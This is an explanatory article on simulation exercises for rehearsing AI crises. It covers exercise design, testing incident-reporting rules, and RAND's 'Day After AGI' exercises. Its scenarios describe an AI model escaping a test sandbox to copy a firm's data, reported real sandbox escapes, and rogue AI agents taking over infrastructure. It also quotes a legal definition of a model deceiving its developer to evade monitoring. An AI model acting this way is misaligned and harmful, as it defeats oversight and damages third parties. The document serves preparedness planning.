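# AI-Assisted Simulation Exercises for Testing AI Governance and Safety Readiness

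## What these exercises are, and the jobs AI can do in them

In a simulation exercise, people face an invented emergency and decide how to respond. Armies have run such exercises for two centuries, and hospitals, banks and disaster agencies for decades. More recently, governments, AI companies and research institutes have begun to rehearse emergencies that AI might cause, such as a model escaping its test environment or a criminal gang using one to attack banks. Designers have also started using language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, for parts of the exercises themselves. It is unclear whether people make the same decisions in a simulation as they would in a real emergency, and whether rehearsing helps an institution cope better when one comes.

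Most of these exercises take one of two forms. A **tabletop exercise** is a discussion in which people play assigned roles and decide how to respond to an emergency, without moving any real resources. In a **wargame**, players with opposing interests make moves and face the consequences. It need not concern war; the players could be a bank and a thief robbing it. Peter Perla's handbook *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) emphasises a loop in which players' decisions shape events and those events shape their next decisions. Many tabletop exercises lack that loop because the organisers write the second half of the scenario in advance. In practice the distinction is loose, and organisers use whichever term participants will prefer.

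### A Friday evening at an AI company

In an invented example, eight employees of an AI company sit in a meeting room. One plays the chief executive, and others play the head of security, the chief lawyer, the head of communications and the engineer on call. The **facilitator**, who leads the discussion and keeps it to the exercise's questions, reads out the **scenario**, which is the players' starting situation. In the scenario, it is 6.40 on a Friday evening, and the company has been testing how well its newest model can find security flaws. The test was set up inside a network that everyone thought was sealed, but a log now shows that the model has spent two hours in the computers of a logistics firm that has nothing to do with the test.

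The exercise runs in **turns**. Each turn is one round of briefing, discussion and decision, and represents a set period in the scenario. Here the first turn takes forty minutes of real time and covers the scenario until nine that evening. The players must decide who may shut the model down, whether to preserve the evidence first, and whether to telephone the logistics firm before they know what the model did there. Halfway through, the facilitator hands the head of communications a printed email in which a journalist asks why the logistics firm's website is offline. The email is an **inject**, new information that arrives during play. Injects keep up the pressure and let the designers steer the group towards a decision it has been avoiding.

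The players decide to cancel the model's passwords and wait until morning before calling anyone. The **adjudicator**, who decides what this achieves, may be a person, a rulebook or an AI. Here, an outside security expert rules that the model can no longer log in, but that a program it left behind is still copying files from the logistics firm's machines. The second turn starts from that ruling on Saturday morning, by which time a night's worth of the firm's data has been copied because the players waited. Without an adjudicator, the facilitator would have read out the same Saturday briefing whatever the players had chosen on Friday. Such a session can still expose a hole in a plan, but it cannot show the players the consequences of their choice.

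After the exercise, someone writes the **after-action report**, an account of what happened and what should change. It might record that three people each believed they had the authority to shut down the model, and that none of them had a phone number that would reach the logistics firm at night. A useful report also names a person to fix each problem and sets a deadline.

The organisers can turn this exercise into a wargame by adding a second team to play the logistics firm, which wants compensation and has no reason to keep quiet. Each team makes its moves without seeing the other's plans.

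### Forecasts, written scenarios and drills

A forecast gives a probability. A forecaster might put a 5% chance on such a break-in next year, and a year later anyone can check the forecast against events. The Friday exercise contains no such number. Its designers chose the story because it strains the company's plans, and they might have chosen it even if they thought it very unlikely. In symbols, if *S* is the emergency and *D* a decision such as waiting until morning, then

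P(*S* and *D*) = P(*S*) × P(*D* | *S*).

Forecasters estimate the first factor, P(*S*), the chance that the emergency happens. An exercise can inform only P(*D* | *S*), the chance that people decide a certain way once it has happened. Suppose twelve of twenty groups wait until morning. Combined with the 5% forecast, that would give a 3% chance that a break-in happens and executives say nothing until morning. This estimate holds only if people in a meeting room, with nothing to lose, wait about as often as real executives would. An exercise's predictive validity is how closely its simulated decisions match real ones, and it can't be taken for granted.

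In a written scenario, the author makes every decision. If a chief executive in a report about 2030 hesitates, it is because the author thinks a chief executive would. Such a scenario may be well argued, and it makes good raw material for an exercise, but readers don't have to commit to anything, and the author can't be surprised by what a character does.

In a live drill, people carry out the response on real systems. The engineer on call would actually shut down a running model, and somebody would dial the emergency number. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows the number, but it takes a drill to discover that the number is disconnected. Drills cost more and can break things, which is one reason organisations hold tabletop exercises first. Journalists sometimes mix the two terms. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) uses the phrase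 "tabletop drills", which is a contradiction by these definitions.

### Where the method comes from

The modern wargame comes from Prussia, where the officer Georg von Reisswitz published the rules of *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") in 1824. Two teams wrote orders to their troops, and an umpire moved the pieces on a map, settled losses with dice and tables, and told each side only what its soldiers could have seen. Later umpires threw out many of the tables and relied on their own judgement, and people are again debating whether to use fixed rules or judgement now that language models can act as umpires. In the 1950s, social scientists at RAND, the American policy research institute, had teams of experts play governments in diplomatic crises instead of commanding troops. RAND's "Day After" exercises followed in the 1990s, first about nuclear weapons and then about attacks on computer networks.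 In the classic version, the players deal with a crisis some years in the future, then with its aftermath, and finally return to the present to decide what their government should do now, which is the purpose of the exercise.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security turned common practice into doctrine with the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). Its discussion-based exercises include tabletop exercises and games, and its operations-based exercises include drills and larger exercises in which whole agencies deploy. HSEEP also sets out a cycle in which planners design an exercise, run it, evaluate it and track the fixes, so the after-action report comes with an improvement plan. Much of the vocabulary above is standard in HSEEP.

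### Exercises about AI and exercises run with AI

"AI wargame" can mean an exercise about an emergency that involves AI, in which the players and the adjudicator may all be people using pen and paper. It can also mean an exercise in which a language model does part of the work, even if the emergency is a flood or a naval blockade.

The US government's first tabletop exercise on an AI attack appears from public accounts to have been run with pen and paper. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, part of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, brought companies together at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Participants said afterwards that an attack on an AI system needs a different plan of who does what from the one for an ordinary hack. By contrast, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human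 vs. Machine*, had language models play a military crisis to compare them with human experts. An exercise can also be about AI and use AI at the same time, for example if a language model plays the executives of an AI company whose model has escaped.

The difference matters when weighing evidence. A minister may learn a great deal from a day-long exercise on an AI crisis, but that isn't evidence that a language model can run one. A model that rules sensibly on tank movements may also be very bad at predicting what a regulator would do to an AI company, because there is hardly any history to learn from.

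### Four jobs for a language model

The Friday exercise has room for a language model in several places.

AI can help prepare an exercise and advise participants during it. Beforehand, a designer can ask it to draft the scenario, the journalist's email and a page of background for each role. During play, it can give the chief lawyer a list of the authorities that the company may have to notify. Mistakes in preparation are easier to catch, because an expert can remove a bad inject before anyone sees it, whereas bad advice in the middle of a turn goes straight into a decision.

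AI can play one unfilled role in the exercise, or all the roles. The organisers give the model a persona, which is a written character description such as "you are the head of security, you have been here for six weeks". This saves the time of people who are hard to get hold of. The comparison in *Human vs. Machine* is one attempt to find out whether the model's choices resemble theirs.

AI can adjudicate by taking the situation at 6.40 and the players' decision and writing what the situation is on Saturday morning. Errors are serious because the next turn starts from this ruling. If the model wrongly writes that cancelling the passwords solves everything, the crisis is over and the players have nothing left to respond to for the rest of the exercise.

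AI can also repeat the game many times. Eight busy people will play that Friday once, perhaps twice. With language models as the players and another as adjudicator, a researcher can run it five hundred times, change one detail, such as having the log arrive on a Tuesday morning, and run it five hundred times more. This job depends on AI doing the others well, because a thousand runs with poor players and a poor adjudicator only measure their faults more precisely. Even then, five hundred runs of one model are closer to one unusual company repeating the same evening than to five hundred different companies.

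A single software system can combine these jobs. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presents Snow Globe, a system in which people, language models or both can handle each stage of a text-based wargame, from writing the scenario to analysing the game afterwards.

How hard any of this is depends on the kind of game. In *Shall We Play a Game?* (September 2025), a review of language models in open-ended wargames, Matlin and colleagues sort wargames by how much freedom the players have and how much the adjudicator has. That gives four combinations, here with simple illustrations of each:

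| | Adjudicator applies fixed rules | Adjudicator uses judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from fixed moves** | Chess: a list of legal moves, and a rule for every result | Players pick one of five policies from a card, and an expert describes what follows |
| **Players may try anything** | Players write any plan they like, and a scoring table turns it into gains and losses | The Friday exercise: any decision, and an expert's ruling on it |

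Computers mastered games in the top left corner long ago, because a program can list the moves and calculate the results. Some games fall between the boxes, such as the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary conversation but then write orders in a fixed format that are resolved by a rulebook. Meta's program Cicero played it at human level in 2022 by combining a language model with a planning system. Nearly all exercises about AI crises belong in the bottom right corner, because nobody can list in advance what a government might do about a runaway model, or look up in a table whether it would work. Language models are the first AI systems that can take part in such a game, because they accept any move that a player can put into words.

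A model's work is also hardest to check in this kind of exercise. If a chess program makes an illegal move, anyone with the rules can prove it. But when a model rules that a logistics firm sues instead of settling, there is no correct answer to look up. Researchers can ask experts whether the ruling is plausible, or see whether the model rules the same way when it gets the same move again, but neither check would establish that the ruling was right.

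### Who runs them in 2026

Governments mostly rehearse AI crises with their own senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Each exercise followed the "Day After" method and had fifteen to twenty senior officials play Cabinet members for two turns. In the scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. Because of that backing, the Cabinet cannot simply blame a foreign company. Legislators have also taken part in exercises, including one in July 2026 that took members of the US Congress through a crisis over Taiwan.

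Finance ministries may be the next to hold such exercises. On 16 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors would hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system, according to a Reuters report cited in Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). The French presidency's communiqué is less definite. As quoted the same day in *G7*, a report by the Italian agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, it says that the ministers discussed how the most advanced AI models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". The agency took this as only partial confirmation of an earlier *Financial Times* story about tabletop exercises. No exercise has taken place yet, and according to EconoTimes, officials have not set a date.

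The G7 could build on an exercise its Cyber Expert Group completed in May 2026, which simulated a large-scale attack across all the G7 jurisdictions and involved finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026). EconoTimes points out that AI can shorten the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it, and that banks sharing a provider can all go down with it. If each turn in an AI version represents a day and the attack takes an hour, the authorities lose before they make their first decision, so the designers would have to change how much time a turn represents. Sweden's financial supervisor has begun an in-depth review of how banks and insurers protect themselves, Colliander reports, but such a review does not test how people will behave when the defences fail.

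AI companies also rehearse, though they say little about it. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately "gaming out" the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. The event they expect is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

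OpenAI's sentence fits the definition of a tabletop exercise fairly well. The rest of Curi's account sounds more like scenario planning, because it doesn't mention roles, turns or rulings. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, will move fast to shut AI down, and they work mainly on educating members of Congress before that happens. This prepares a company for the political response to a disaster, but a company could do it very well and still have nobody who knows, outside office hours, whether they are allowed to switch the model off.

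## Turning a rule or safety plan into something an exercise can test

Laws, company safety frameworks and response plans contain many promises about emergencies, such as that the company will report serious incidents or that the head of security will stop a dangerous model. Executives asked in a meeting whether the company would keep such a promise will say yes, and probably mean it. To learn more, exercise designers have to put them in a situation where keeping the promise takes some work.

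### From a sentence to a test

Designers can turn a sentence into a test in five steps.

1. Pick one clause that somebody could break. Nobody can break "we take incidents seriously", but "we will report a breach within five days" will do.
2. Write down what someone must notice, decide and do for the clause to work, and put a job title next to each.
3. Write an event that triggers the clause, without mentioning the clause. An inject that begins "a reportable incident has occurred" does the hardest part of the players' work for them.
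4. Agree before play what counts as success and what counts as failure. Afterwards almost any outcome can look reasonable, especially to the people responsible for it.
5. Decide what the observers will write down. Times, names and the documents that players open are more useful than impressions of how the discussion went.

By writing down the job titles, designers may find before the exercise starts that nobody is responsible for noticing a problem. It can also be unclear how bad things must get before someone acts. The officials in RAND Europe's exercises wanted agreed thresholds for escalating a crisis.

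### A worked example: five days to report a breach

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. Measure 9.3 of the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

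The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. A root-cause analysis can come later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Suppose the AI company from the Friday exercise has signed the code, and its model is already on sale in the EU. The exercise can test the code's five-day reporting deadline. To meet it, the company's staff must notice that a break-in at another firm and their own security test are the same event, decide that this is a serious breach, and send the report. The code lets a company record which facts it does not have yet, so an unfinished investigation is a poor excuse for reporting late.

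In this version, the designers spread the facts over several days and give them to different people. In the original Friday exercise, participants could identify the victim from the log immediately, which would make this test too easy.

| Time in the scenario | Inject | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18.40 | A log shows that the model contacted an outside address during the test. Nobody recognises the address. | Engineer on call |
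| Saturday 10.00 | A logistics firm announces that an unknown attacker has copied its customer records. | Head of communications |
| Sunday 16.00 | A contractor writes that the address "probably" belongs to the logistics firm. | Engineer on call |
| Monday 9.00 | The hosting company replies that forty customers share the address. | Head of security |
| Monday 14.00 | The police ask the company to tell nobody about the break-in for a week. | Chief executive |
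| Tuesday 11.00 | The logistics firm sends files that prove the model was there. It adds that its deliveries to hospitals have stopped. | Deputy to the chief lawyer |

The company's response plan allows only the chief lawyer to report to a regulator. On Saturday morning, the facilitator sends the chief lawyer out of the room. In the scenario, the lawyer will be on a mountain without a phone for the next four days.

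Before play, the designers must settle when the clock starts. There are at least three candidates, and counting a day as twenty-four hours, they give these deadlines:

| The company became aware on | Deadline for a cybersecurity breach | Deadline for a disruption of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18.40, with the log | Wednesday 18.40 | Sunday 18.40 |
| Sunday 16.00, with the contractor's "probably" | Friday 16.00 | Tuesday 16.00 |
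| Tuesday 11.00, with the proof | Sunday 11.00 | Thursday 11.00 |

Measure 9.3 doesn't make clear when the five days begin. A company has a duty to report as soon as it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach, but the five days run from when it becomes "aware" of the model's involvement. On Sunday evening, lawyers could argue over whether a strong suspicion counts as awareness, and whether the company knows something when only its engineer does. On Monday the hosting company's reply weakens the suspicion, but Measure 9.3 has no provision for stopping the clock. The law firm Latham & Watkins has pointed out that the code also leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so the players may disagree about whether there is anything to report.

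Real incidents can be just as messy. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face shut down a break-in days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

For this exercise, the designers start the clock on Sunday at 16.00, because "probably" comes close to a reasonable likelihood. The team succeeds if an authorised person sends a report by Friday at 16.00 that covers the seven points or marks what is missing. A complete report sent the following Monday fails, even though a half-empty one sent on Wednesday would pass if it marked the gaps. A lawyer may object to the choice of Sunday, but it is better to settle this before the exercise than to let the team choose a start time afterwards that makes its report count as on time.

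If stopping the hospital deliveries counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the deadline falls to two days. The players then have five hours left on the designers' clock, but on the Friday clock they missed the deadline on Sunday evening, before they knew about it. The designers need a second success condition, such as a report by 16.00 on Tuesday or a recorded reason why the two-day deadline does not apply. The chief lawyer would be back in time for a Friday deadline but not for this one, so someone else has to sign, and the deputy may not know whether a deputy is allowed to.

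The police request creates a conflict between two duties, because keeping quiet for a week means missing the Friday deadline. Measure 9.3 makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define them, so the team must decide whether the request qualifies. It could also ask the police whether a confidential report to the AI Office would do any harm, a simple question that people tend to forget under pressure.

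US state laws add more reporting deadlines. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). An analysis written for the California Assembly describes the longer period as 15 days "of the incident", which would make the deadline earlier if the incident wasn't discovered immediately. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the state's announcement, as reported by CIO Dive, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after learning that it occurred. A company that puts only the 15-day deadline in its plan could miss the others.

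During play, the observers record when each player first says that the model might be behind the break-in, and when the engineer and the head of communications first compare what they know. They also note which clock the team uses, who chose it, whether anyone opened the response plan, and who approved the report. These notes make it possible to explain in the after-action report why the company was late.

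### Testing the people and testing the plan

Suppose the team sends no report until the following Monday. The players may have ignored the company's response plan, or they may have followed it, and it required every report to go through a lawyer who couldn't be reached. More training might help in the first case, but in the second it would only make people better at following a plan that causes the delay.

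To test the people, organisers present the events without reminding players of the plan, and observers note which steps they skip. To test the plan, the facilitator hands it out, reads each step aloud and insists that players follow it even where it seems foolish. If the report is still late, the plan is at fault. Meeting the deadline can also be misleading, because a resourceful deputy may manage it despite a bad plan by telephoning the AI Office without permission. If the after-action report records only "deadline met", the plan would stay as it was and could fail once that deputy changes jobs.

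The same distinction applies to laws. A developer could follow SB 53 perfectly and the state might still hear nothing about the logistics firm, because the California Legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
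- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

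In the worked example, the model took customer records and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that a California emergency official told a hearing in August 2026 that the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold" either. Only the deception part of the law's definition mentions evaluations, and the rest depends on harm. KQED's explanation, which was partly that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, is therefore too broad.

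A lawyer could have found this out without an exercise, in an afternoon before the law passed, by checking an invented break-in against the definition. Whether the result is a failure depends on what the law is for. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, write that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, a law that lets a break-in like this one go unreported does badly. The state may yet change the law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations, not yet law, to expand incident reporting and to let the state order the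 immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

### Testing a proposal by writing a story

A proposal has no staff to test and no record of use, but someone can write a scenario in which it becomes law and see whether it helps. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecast *AI 2027*, named this practice "scenario scrutiny". Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when their supporters try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy improves the world. At each step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether each actor has done what best serves its interests.

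The post lists six weaknesses this can expose. A proposal may be little more than an appeal to values that nobody opposes, such as "democratic" development of AI, or it may rest on a bad analogy with earlier technologies. Its supporters may not have thought about what happens after they succeed, or may assume that a rival will ignore its own interests. Parts of the proposal may contradict each other, or it may miss the main problem.

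The group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but when it wrote the story it realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to build that technology, and this changed which policies it put first.

California's proposed shutdown power would be a good subject for the same treatment. Suppose the state orders a company to switch off its newest model on a Friday evening. Someone at the company has to receive the order and believe it is genuine. Customers, possibly including hospitals, may be running the model on servers the company doesn't control. A company losing millions of dollars an hour has a strong reason to ask a judge to suspend the order, so the scenario should include a judge, who will need evidence that the state may not have. Supporters of the power should have an answer to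 each of these problems, although none of them proves that the power is a bad idea.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that passing is not enough. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but wouldn't treat as enough reason to hire the builder. It also warns that a detailed story can make its author overconfident and attached to one version of the future. It recommends outside reviewers and several different scenarios. A commenter on the post objected that some leaders act on whim and not in their country's interest, which is a fair criticism of any story that relies on incentives.

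An author working alone may also miss moves that a player would find, such as a way for the company's lawyer to get around the order. The group makes a similar point about its own tabletop exercise, where each participant follows the incentives of an assigned role. It has since published its policy recommendations as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt them.

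Auracelle AI Governance Labs, working with Bath Spa University, wants to test rules through play. It presented its method on 7 July 2026 at the WSIS Forum, a United Nations meeting on digital policy. According to the session description, ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), players from government, industry, civil society, universities and the military negotiate across time zones, not necessarily all at once. The organisers then test the rule, for example by having an opponent attack it or an alliance break up. They want to find out whether a treaty clause or regulation holds up, rather than who responds or how fast.

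That is a sensible aim, but there is very little evidence so far of how well the method works. The ITU page links to a demonstration video and reports no results. It does not identify any clause the method has tested, any weakness found or the number of players. It also gives no criterion for deciding that a rule has "held", and setting one is the hardest part of the design. The organisers' claim that no equivalent method exists is too strong, because the AI Futures Project had already proposed testing policies against scenarios and credited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute with earlier work on AI legislation.

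### Who writes the events

Designers decide which failures can appear in an exercise. In the worked example, the chief lawyer is unreachable because a designer thought of it, and a company that passes has shown only that it can cope with the problems on the designer's list. Designers who work for the company may leave out an event because they know the company would handle it badly, or because it would embarrass the person who commissioned the exercise. Honest designers can leave events out too, because people who wrote a plan tend to imagine the emergencies it was written for.

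One answer is to have outsiders write the events, as Australia's National AI Centre does for ordinary businesses. Its facilitator guide, *Test your scenario* (2026), contains three one-hour exercises for groups of three to five people. In one, a chatbot misleads customers; in another, a recruitment tool may be discriminating against applicants; and in the third, a grant application written with AI contains false citations. Anyone in the organisation can be the facilitator, but they must use the injects as written and may not change the core of the scenario. Participants see the scenario for the first time on the day.

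The guide's best advice is on handling vague answers. If someone says "we would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. A team without a policy will quickly discover that it lacks one. The session ends with up to three priority problems and one to three actions that the organisation could realistically take in the next few months.

The Australian exercises are much looser than the five-day test. The National AI Centre tells organisers to create a no-blame setting and present the session as learning, not assessment, so there is no pass mark and nobody rules on what a decision achieves. That suits a small business that has never discussed who is responsible for its chatbot. It would not show whether a particular reporting procedure works, because every organisation gets the same three scenarios, which can't be aimed at a clause in one company's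 plan. Outsiders' habits can also shape the scenarios they write, and the centre discloses that it used AI to help generate the concepts for these ones.

A company can combine the two approaches by giving its plan to outsiders, who write the events and success criteria and keep them hidden from the players. An opposing team, as in a wargame, may also find a weakness that no designer had considered. Real incidents are another source of events that the company did not choose. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the codified law on Counsel Stack. The office must anonymise and aggregate the information, so designers may learn what kinds of incident occurred but not details such as who failed to contact whom.

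## How exercises with human experts run, from briefing to report

Most exercises about AI crises follow one of two designs. In one, all the participants sit on a single committee that advises a president or prime minister, as in RAND's "Day After AGI" series. In the other, several teams pursue different aims and interfere with each other, as in Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition.

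### A two-hour crisis meeting

RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour tabletop exercise for ten to sixteen people that needs no preparation. The players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of top officials that advises the president in a crisis. Each player represents an office but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds it. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who would also chair the real meeting.

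The two hours go roughly like this:

1. An expert briefs the committee. The date is 12 to 18 months in the future, and the world is as it is today unless the briefing mentions a change. Somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.
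2. The players question the expert. They then discuss their aims and the courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, and settle on advice for the president.
3. The second turn begins a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, made the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.
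4. The committee gives new advice, and the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their old advice. Some groups also work backwards to what the government could have done before the attack.

RAND writes both briefings in advance, so the players' advice cannot change what happens. A committee that mobilises against China in the first turn will learn a week later that AI agents carried out the attack, but it will not face a Chinese fleet sent in response. The exercise can show only what players want to do and what they disagree about.

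What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move forces to forestall China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| An AI that nobody controls | Work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading |

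A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. This is the report's most useful finding, and readers can check the reasoning without trusting the players. It explains why all four groups spent time on who was responsible, and why players wanted the government to trace AI-enabled attacks faster. Some looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and cutting off data centres the attacker might have compromised. The possibility of further attacks made the players more willing to take aggressive and disruptive measures.

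After the second briefing, the players had to work out the motives of an opponent that would not talk to them and decide how to fight it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. By this point, all four groups wanted to cooperate with China and thought a private channel for this should exist before any crisis.

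### What the players asked for

RAND sorts the requests into capabilities, which are things the government should be able to do, and playbooks, which are response plans written in advance. The capabilities were:

- shutting down selected machines and control systems, together with the companies that make and run them;
- analysing an unfamiliar AI model quickly, including who owns it and whether the attack was an accident;
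- deterring other countries from taking advantage of the crisis;
- counterattacking a rogue AI;
- communicating over channels that the AI has not compromised;
- switching infrastructure such as finance, food supply and health care to backup systems;
- talking privately to China about a rogue AI.

The playbooks covered messages to the public, rapid diplomacy, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, continuing AI research during a cyberattack, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

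All four groups had plans for the second turn that required the government to coordinate with companies, allies and civil society, but players in only one run pointed out that an AI like this would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network. The other three groups seem to have planned responses that relied on communications that might not work. This is a good reason to run a scenario more than once and to avoid ranking ideas by how many groups had them.

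Some requests left open what to do. Players in two groups agreed that the government needed a message for the public, but not on what it should say. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous robots, while others thought that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. "Develop a public messaging playbook" is a fair summary of that discussion, but it leaves out the hard part, which is deciding whether to ask civilians to help.

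### Who was in the room

The four groups were very different, as the numbers given by Smith and colleagues show:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top US officials, current or former | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other US government staff, current or former | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

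Of the fifty players, 17 had worked in government and 33 were analysts. Everyone in the fourth run was a current or former official, whereas nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues give these two runs equal weight when they write that players "in all exercises" raised a point. A junior analyst may well know more about AI than a former deputy secretary, but if that analyst tells the committee that the government has no plan for shutting down infected robots, the government may have one that the analyst has never seen.

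RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from other agencies with national security duties. It also invited people whom invitees and its own experts recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. Some invitees were not technical experts. This way of recruiting is sensible, but it favours people who already think that AI could cause a national emergency, because sceptics are less likely to spend an afternoon on the exercise.

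In "Two Moonshots", another exercise in the series, China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, and then an American company says it has already built it and asks Washington for support. RAND ran the exercise six times, and Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice followed from what they feared most. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's, while those more worried about AI safety were prepared to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. If players' views decide the advice, then the choice of whom to invite largely decides it too. An organiser could address this by asking players for their views before the briefing and reporting each camp's advice separately.

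### From notes to findings

A dedicated notetaker sits in on each run and listens for issues, capabilities and playbooks, including needs that players only imply. For example, if players argue for ten minutes about which power stations to disconnect, the notetaker may record that the committee needs a list of vulnerable infrastructure. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then compare the notes from all the runs and decide which judgements mattered most.

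This turns a two-hour conversation into something a ministry can use, but readers have to take a lot on trust. There is no transcript, and Smith and colleagues do not describe having a second analyst sort the notes independently. They report that one point came up in two runs and another in one run, but they do not identify the runs, so nobody outside RAND can tell whether the officials and the analysts wanted different things. The categories also influence the results. Notetakers who listen for missing capabilities will report them, and the form has no obvious place to record a player's view that the government already has too many capabilities.

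RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, as good facilitators do. But if a later group talks more about shutdowns, that may be because the new version gave them a better shutdown option. Smith and colleagues mention the changes in a footnote but don't list them.

Four runs would be a small sample even if the scenario had been identical each time. Suppose 70% of all possible committees would raise a certain point. If the runs are independent, the chance that all four raise it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so a point raised by "all exercises" could easily be one that three in ten committees would miss. The runs were also not fully independent, because the same organisation chose the players and wrote the questions.

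### The same meeting with other emergencies

By the time RAND published the first report of the series in October 2025, it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times and collected more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, one of its organisers. That works out at 13 or 14 people per run. RAND now counts its simulations in the hundreds on its page for the *"Day After" AGI Games*.

The largest exercise with a published report is "Viral Uplift", which had 119 participants in ten runs. In its scenario, a virus generated with AI accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that players disagreed about whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them altogether, and about whether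 to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. Players also worried that security measures would harm science and business. They gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

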